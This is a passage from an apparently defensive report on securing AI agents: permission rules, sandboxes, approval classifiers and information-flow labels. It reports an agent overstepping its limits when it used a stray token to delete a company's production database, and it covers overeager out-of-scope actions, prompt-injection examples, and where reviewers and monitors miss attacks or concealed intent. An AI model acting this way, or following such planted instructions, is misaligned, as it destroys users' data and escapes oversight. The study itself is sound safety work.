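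When a model already resists an attack, a benchmark may show only a rule's drawbacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of permitted payees with two current models, each of which had resisted all 20 attack attempts. The list cut utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. But it also blocked seven calls that the attacker wanted, so the models weren't ignoring the planted instructions entirely.

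Policies also go out of date. If the user in the email example moves to another team, the harness will prompt them about every email to the new manager, which is annoying but easy to notice. It will also keep allowing emails to Sam Lee, with no error message to show that this permission should have ended.

### Command shells and sandboxes

Coding agents often have a tool that can run any command on the computer. A permission policy must then be applied to one tool name and a line of text that could do almost anything. Forbidding the usual delete command achieves little, because the agent can write a short program that deletes the same files. A list of permitted commands is safer, but it may include the command that runs a project's tests, and the agent can edit those tests to run other code.

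A check also applies only to the calls that pass through it. Users can add Progent's proxy without changing the agent, but Shi and colleagues note that the proxy can't control built-in tools that bypass it. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

A sandbox avoids the need to interpret commands, because the operating system limits what any of them can do:

- **Files:** The agent might be able to change the project folder, read a few system libraries, and see nothing else.
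- **Network:** Connections might go only to a short list of addresses, such as the site that supplies software packages.
- **Processes:** Programs that the agent starts are subject to the same limits, and they can't inspect or stop programs outside the sandbox.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies least privilege in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent runs in an isolated compartment that has channels only to the tool functions its task needs. The researchers ran AgentDojo's injections and also put a script in the compartment to act as an attacker in full control of the agent. The script is a harder test than an injection because the result doesn't depend on whether a model resists.

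The protection a sandbox gives depends on the channels it leaves open. If one of them lets the agent call the email function, the kernel can't determine whether an email is going to the right person, so something behind the channel still has to check the address.

### The April 2026 database deletion

Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what an agent can do on systems outside its sandbox. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that it was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem.

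To do this, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. In a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, founder Jer Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. He said the company would never have stored the token there if it had known that the token could also delete production data.

Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, published Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent sent its command directly to the programming interface, which carried it out immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the programming interface.

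Both companies had reason to play down their own part, but their accounts of the token agree. Crane said that Railway gave no warning about how much access it had, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access. Crane also blamed Railway for letting one call delete a volume and its backups without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

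Railway already offered tokens for a single project or a single environment within it. A token that worked only in staging could not have deleted the production database. But PocketOS had created the token involved to manage domains, probably for its live services, and a token with full powers over production might also have allowed the deletion. The safest token for that job would have allowed only domain changes. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside apps acting on a user's behalf has permissions that detailed.

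A short token lifetime would also have helped, since a token that expired once the domains were set up would have been useless to the agent. Railway's MCP server issues short-lived tokens, keeps them off the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. A sandbox that hid the unrelated file would have prevented this deletion even with an overly powerful token.

### When one agent delegates to another

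An agent may gain authority by handing part of its task to another agent. Suppose the email assistant can write only to colleagues but can send requests to a scheduling agent that can write to anyone. An attacker who tricks the assistant can then reach outsiders through the scheduling agent, which becomes a confused deputy in turn. Checking each agent against its own role, as Uppala's proxy does, would not stop this, because the scheduling agent's role allows it to write to outsiders.

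Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each agent a scope $S = (R, A, D, X)$. It consists of the resources the agent can use ($R$), the types of action it can take ($A$), the classes of data it can handle ($D$), and the combinations of actions it must not perform ($X$). When agent 1 delegates to agent 2, code outside the models works out a new scope $(R', A', D', X')$ for agent 2:

$$R' = R_1 \cap R_2, \quad A' = A_1 \cap A_2, \quad D' = D_1 \cap D_2, \quad X' = X_1 \cup X_2.$$

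The second agent keeps only the permissions that both agents have, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. While working for the email assistant, the scheduling agent could therefore write only to colleagues. Limits on total damage also carry over, so an agent can't reset them by delegating. Muruaga proves that under these rules, the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one agent to the next.

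Some harm comes from a combination of actions, so checking each action separately misses it. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to email outsiders can leak the documents by doing both. Muruaga's system records what has happened in the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether a model resisted the attack. In AgentDojo, the success rate of data theft fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task. The success rate of attacks that manipulated data fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The system doesn't validate the arguments of each call, so a permitted action can still have the wrong target. Utility was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points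 lower in the other.

In the email example, if the Project X emails are confidential and Sam Lee uses an outside address, a rule against reading confidential mail and then writing to outsiders would block the summary. It would also block a message that only asked Sam for a meeting, because the rule checks whether the agent has read confidential mail, not whether the message contains any of it.

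## Reviewing actions before they run: human approval and classifiers

A rule that blocks outside email once the agent has read confidential mail will block meeting requests as well as leaks. The user can usually tell the two apart, so the harness can pause the tool call and ask. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shows the user most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and waits for approval before running them. But people who face the same question dozens of times a day tend to stop reading it, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by letting a second model make most of these decisions.

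### Why approval prompts wear out

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and if one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them. The rejection rate for plans, which Claude can present for approval before it starts work, is more informative. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. It doesn't show that they catch dangers in plans, because they may just want a different design.

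Users also write rules to stop the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete or upload files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff similarly let the company's coding agent, Codex, run every command that begins with "python".

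More careful review would not solve the problem, because agents produce more than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

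The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The published totals also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

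The study probably understates how well people review commands in their own work. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and developers may read more closely when their own database could be damaged. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the results can't distinguish reliably careful people from lucky ones. The vendor ran the sessions, and Anthropic, which sells auto mode, published the results. Anthropic gives no false positive rates for this study, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more commands overall.

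Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps partly according to the task, and a model graded the harm.

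### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted runs and agents built with Anthropic's development kit still started in manual mode.

A tool call passes through up to five steps:

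1. The harness applies the permission rules. Deny rules block the call. Tools that only read or search files run at once, as do calls that match a narrow allow rule. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, on the reasoning that developers can inspect and reverse them through version control.
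3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the call runs.
4. If the filter flags the call, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the reasoning stage also objects, the agent receives a refusal with the reason, and an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block.

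The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover irreversible deletion, switching off logs, and searching stored credentials for a usable token, as the agent did before it deleted PocketOS's database. After the block rules, the classifier considers a short list of exceptions and then whether the user authorised the action. It has to judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must assess the script's contents. Anthropic later added hard denies for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

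After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, as in a scripted run, it ends the process. The limit matters because an agent that can retry forever might eventually find a wording that gets through.

Delegation needs separate checks. When the main agent gives a subtask to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the subagent's work would look authorised even if the user never asked for it. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates, while the classifier can still compare the subtask with the user's request. The classifier also checks the subagent's whole history when the subagent finishes, in case something it read redirected it. A flag at that stage only adds a warning to the results. The subagent's actions have already run by then, although each one went through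 the same review as the main agent's.

### What the classifier reads

Auto mode gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose and all tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't sway the classifier with arguments, such as a claim that the user approved something earlier. Removing tool results keeps out most text that strangers could have written. If a web page persuades the agent to upload a password file, the classifier receives the upload command but not the page, and nothing in the user's request supports the command. A separate injection probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. In Anthropic's tests, adding the prose and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages along with the prose and tool results produced the fewest misses, but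 the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't identify what a command refers to. An agent might look up a list of jobs and then cancel number 4172. The list shows who owns that job, but the command contains only the number. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with a common checking procedure. Given an explicit rule about which jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

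Anthropic now gives the classifier some of this information directly, which is safer than having it read everything the agent has read. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, Anthropic supplies the state of the code repository. For an upload, Anthropic checks whether the destination is public or private and gives the classifier the result.

### How often it makes mistakes

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of tool calls: ordinary calls from real use, overeager actions from real use, and synthetic examples of data leaks.

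| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure deserves the most attention, but it comes from the smallest sample, 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, compared with about 4% to 7% for the 1,000 synthetic leaks. The interval also doesn't account for how the actions were selected. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

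The table also shows that adding the reasoning stage reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous calls through. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 85 calls in every 1,000 and catch 0.93 dangerous ones on average. With the reasoning stage, false blocks would fall to about four and catches to 0.83. Anthropic's tradeoff seems good for most coding work but poor for an agent with access to a hospital's records.

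To see how the classifier coped with deliberate attacks, Anthropic worked with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful ones, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment, and Apollo tested it again. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed and lost about 2% of those it had previously caught. That is decent evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't report whether the change also raised false alarms. (It also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which no attack on auto mode succeeded.)

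### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier found a request on the right subject but didn't check whether it covered such a drastic action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

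Vague requests are common, and auto mode does much worse on them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files to the same effect. Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The study used ambiguous tasks on purpose, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but they do show that the 17% depends heavily on how clearly users express themselves.

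Yang and colleagues used the same tasks in November 2026 to find out what was going wrong. In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewing model approves. Across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba), the reviewers approved 54% to 93% of such out-of-scope actions.

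Most of these mistakes were hardly the reviewer's fault. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. Nobody had said that the agent should leave colleagues' files alone. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user and to a particular component. They submitted the same actions again:

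| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The change reduced both kinds of error because it gave the reviewers the information they needed. This is unusual, since tightening a threshold normally reduces one kind and increases the other. The rows aren't a fair ranking of the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's figures rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its classifier was also inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of those 24 actions on three occasions with the original requests.

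Using stronger models as reviewers did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the reasoning stage and the product treats a missing answer as a block. Its false blocks also rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

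Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks from the start with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) removed the statement of what the user consented to, and the share of Claude Code runs with overeager actions rose from 0% to 17.1%. A benchmark that spells out the limits in every task can therefore make an agent look safer than it will be with ordinary users.

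Yang and colleagues took the sentences they added from the benchmark's answer key, so those sentences were always correct and complete. Real users often don't know which limits matter until an agent crosses one. A company could write the common limits into a standing policy, and an agent could ask about any limits a request leaves unclear. Nobody has yet shown how close either approach would come to the results in the table.

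### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, Auto-review, works alongside a sandbox in which Codex can act without review. Codex needs approval for anything the sandbox doesn't permit, such as reaching a blocked website or writing outside its folders. With Auto-review on, a separate agent makes that decision in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times, compared with the 720 times it would have stopped in manual mode.

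The reviewer's approval rate is about 99%, higher than the 97% that made the Claude Code users look careless. This is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools, narrow allow rules, edits in the project | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and results |
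| When repeated denials stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

The catch rates come from different tests, so Auto-review's 90.3% doesn't show that it is the better reviewer. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code. OpenAI's documentation, in a copy from May 2026, lists the user as the default reviewer and Auto-review as an option.

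The biggest difference is in what the reviewer reads. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives tool results and can look things up, although it rarely does. It can therefore find out who owns job 4172, but it can also read text that an attacker planted. OpenAI says its testers were able to mislead the reviewer into approving a command in some cases. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. OpenAI says most of the additional actions it approved weren't serious enough to deny.

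Codex had the worst miss rate in the study by Yang and colleagues, despite reading more. One reason is that its reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do, and a low risk can outweigh a lack of authorisation. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. In its explanations, the reviewer usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible, but losing files may still matter to the colleague who owned them.

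OpenAI handles overrides more strictly. A user can overrule a denial, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks it. This avoids a classifier wrongly applying one approval to all similar actions.

Auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so its protection depends on where the user sets the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz and colleagues add that it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intent, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage within the sandbox.

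### Where people should still review

Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August, after seeing the results of the tester study, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The study doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured people clicking through routine prompts and did not test an engineer who knows the system and carefully examines one important command.

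Routine approval clicks add little protection. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. Asking users to confirm everything a classifier has already approved would therefore bring back hundreds of prompts for almost no gain. If users are asked about only a handful of actions a week, however, they can give each one the kind of attention they seem to give plans.

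Some Anthropic customers use auto mode every day but make exceptions, according to interviews in Vorwerck's (2026) *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The interviews feature satisfied customers and appear on the vendor's website, but the exceptions make sense because sent messages and deleted databases are hard to undo. Code can enforce these exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves a tool covered by an explicit "ask" rule, so the classifier can't approve the call on its own.

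Expertise and time don't guarantee an independent decision, though. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners analysed data with a coding agent. They faced several choices between two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour each time. The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. This suggests that a reviewer who hears the agent's case first will tend to accept it, but the trial doesn't show that experts would approve a dangerous command, because neither option was wrong.

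An approval prompt for a high-stakes action should therefore leave out the agent's argument, as the input to auto mode's classifier does. The harness can look up the facts itself. Before the PocketOS deletion, it could have shown the user that the volume held the production database, that deleting the volume would also delete its backups, and that the command would take effect immediately.

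## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A rule that stops an agent from emailing outsiders once it has read confidential mail is crude, because it depends on only one fact about the session. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, tracks more detail. The harness labels each piece of data with how far to trust it and who may read it. Anything the agent makes from the data inherits the label, and the harness checks labels against a policy before it runs a tool call.

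### Labels and the join rule

An integrity label is either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the harness works out the label of the result with an operation called the join, written $\sqcup$:

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i, R_1 \cap R_2), \quad i = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } i_1 = i_2 = T, \\ U & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

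The result is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Only the sender and recipients of an email may read it, so anything the agent writes after reading both emails has the permitted readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The harness therefore won't let the agent reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

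It is hard to tell which parts of a language model's context influenced a given sentence of its output, so Costa and colleagues give each output the join of the labels on everything in the context. This is cautious, since a reply to Marco about lunch would get the same label as one containing the sales figures.

### Two policies

Let $\ell_f$ be the label of the context in which the model decided to make a tool call, and let $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ be the labels of the call's arguments. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential action only if

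$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (T, \cdot),$$

where the dot stands for any set of readers. In words, nothing untrusted may have influenced the decision to act or the details of the action. A developer can relax this for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting untrusted text in the body of a message.

The permitted-flow policy applies to calls that send data out. If $S$ is the set of people who may read the data and $R$ is the set of recipients, the harness allows the call only if

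$$R \subseteq S,$$

so every recipient must already have permission to read what the agent is sending.

Under permitted flow, an injection can still make the agent send an email, but only to people who could already read the contents. A developer can require each action to satisfy both policies or either one. Accepting either lets a user deliberately share a confidential document with someone new, as long as no untrusted text has entered the context. After that, the agent can send data only to people who are already allowed to read it.

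### The email task with labels

Suppose emails from inside the company are trusted and all others are untrusted. A colleague has emailed the user and the manager, Sam Lee, about Project X. A stranger has also sent the user an email that mentions Project X and contains an instruction to forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The harness accepts either policy for sending email.

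| Event | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the Project X emails to go to Sam | Trusted, readable by anyone |
| The model requests a search, which the harness runs because it only reads | Trusted, readable by anyone |
| The search returns the colleague's email | Trusted, readable by the user, the colleague and Sam |
| The search also returns the stranger's email | Untrusted, readable by the user only |
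| The model follows the planted instruction and requests an email to the outside address | The harness blocks the call |

The blocked call fails the trusted-action policy because the context is untrusted, and the permitted-flow policy because the outside address isn't a permitted reader. The harness would have blocked the same call even if the stranger had sent only an ordinary invoice.

Suppose instead that the model ignores the planted instruction and tries to send the email the user wanted. The harness blocks this call too, because the context is still untrusted and Sam is not allowed to read it. After one outside email, the harness treats every later action as suspect. When Costa and colleagues added policy checks to an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, the share of Slack tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

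### Hiding untrusted text in variables

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to keep untrusted text away from the planner, their name for the model that chooses the actions. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, the harness stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. FIDES builds on the dual-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) summarises it, a privileged model has tools but is never given untrusted data, which a quarantined model without tools processes instead.

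The email task then runs as follows:

1. The planner requests the search. The harness stores the text of the emails in a variable, `emails`.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `emails`. The harness stores the answer in another variable, `summary`, which inherits the labels of the emails.
3. The planner requests an email to Sam Lee with `summary` as the body. The harness inserts the actual text only when it makes the call.

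The planner's context contains only the user's request and two variable names, so it is still trusted. The decision to send and Sam's address both come from the user, so a policy that accepts untrusted text in the body allows the call. The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to return an empty one. A policy that also required a trusted body would prevent that, but then the agent couldn't send any summary of outside email.

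In other tasks, the next step depends on what the emails contain. If a user asks for a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the planner has to learn whether any email does. It can ask the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. FIDES records this restriction in the label, so a policy can refuse untrusted text but accept an untrusted yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the guests into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. An attacker could still get a fake meeting into the calendar, but couldn't make the agent transfer money instead.

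Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the results below don't measure how well these answers work. The planner can also open a variable and read the full text, after which the planner's context is untrusted.

### What the guarantee covers

If the labels and policies are correct, no tool call that breaks a policy will run, whatever the planner outputs. This guarantee depends on the user, the developer's instructions and the tools being trustworthy, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks or malicious tool descriptions. It also doesn't stop the agent from sending the summary to the wrong Sam.

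Correct labeling may be the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, and Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. One missing label on a tool that reads email would therefore let planted instructions through as if the developer had written them. Labels can also be too coarse. GitHub's server for agents can label everything from a private code repository as trusted, including a stranger's message that an employee pasted into a bug report.

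The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent opens one public web page if a takeover is going ahead and another if it isn't. Neither address contains anything secret, but whoever runs the two sites learns the answer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES for leaving this gap and argues that attackers can make such leaks efficient. Costa and colleagues accept the gap to keep the system usable, because closing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read confidential data.

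### FIDES on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES's policy checks switched off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, the benchmark's scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none were real. Their reasons included that the harness had blocked calls and that the policy permitted messages, so the count of zero depends on accepting their policies as the right ones.

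The cost in completed tasks was high. These are the percentages completed without an attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, completion fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES. Most of the loss came from the variables. FIDES averaged only 61% even with the checks off, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A better model should reduce this part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

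A better model can't complete the tasks that the policy is meant to block. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the same behavior that prompt injections exploit. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on what the agent reads along the way, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

### Counting human interventions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparisons like the one in the table. FIDES has to finish each task without help, while the ordinary agent takes consequential actions that a cautious company would make it ask about. They therefore count how often a person would have to step in. Let $v(\tau)$ be the number of calls in run $\tau$ that the policy doesn't allow automatically. The human-in-the-loop load is the total over all completed tasks,

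$$\text{load} = \sum_{\tau \text{ completed}} v(\tau),$$

and the completion rate within $k$ interventions is

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tasks completed with } v(\tau) \leq k}{\text{number of tasks}}.$$

Setting $k$ to zero measures what an agent can do alone, and an unlimited $k$ gives the ordinary completion rate. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Completed without intervention | Load |
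|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asking only when a check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, asking only when a check fails | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, labels let an agent do more unattended. The first two agents completed the same tasks overall, but the one with labels needed a third fewer interventions.

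Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES, tells the planner which labels and policies apply and requires it to give a justification before opening a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes the data's label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten calls. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten without asking again.

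Without intervention, Prudentia completed up to 9% more of the tasks than FIDES. With o4-mini, it cut the load by a factor of 1.9, from 36.8 to 19.2, while overall completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. This was the best case, but the load hardly changed with o3-mini.

These figures come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every request in a successful run, so they don't measure how well people judge what they endorse. If a stranger slipped a harmful eleventh item into the to-do list and the user skimmed the list, the agent would carry out that item without another prompt. Separate approvals would show the user that action on its own. But approval fatigue makes the eleventh prompt in a row a weak safeguard, and a user who faces only one prompt may read it properly. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

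Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for confidentiality. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether private data should be released depends too much on the situation for the user to give blanket permission, so the user decides on each call separately.

### Labels for shell commands

FIDES relies on tools with predictable effects, such as one that sends an email. The effects of a shell command are harder to predict, so the harness can't work out the labels in advance. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) instead watches the command as it runs, records which files it opens and which sites it contacts, and joins their labels. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows and otherwise asks the user. It checks each network request before sending it, because it can't take back data that has reached another server.

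The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office-type tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They compared it with a permissive sandbox that had to ask about most commands because it couldn't guarantee they were safe. In the attack runs, the attacker gained full control of the model's output as soon as the planted text reached the model, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

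| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Office tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approvals | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Office tasks completed, nobody to approve | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Successful attacks, nobody to approve | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

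In 39 of 45 attack runs with approvals, Flowsh's first prompt to the user was about the attack itself. Users are more likely to notice an attack there than after a string of harmless prompts. But the simulated approver in these tests always answered correctly, and Kim and colleagues note that nobody has checked whether the extra information about data flows helps real users decide.

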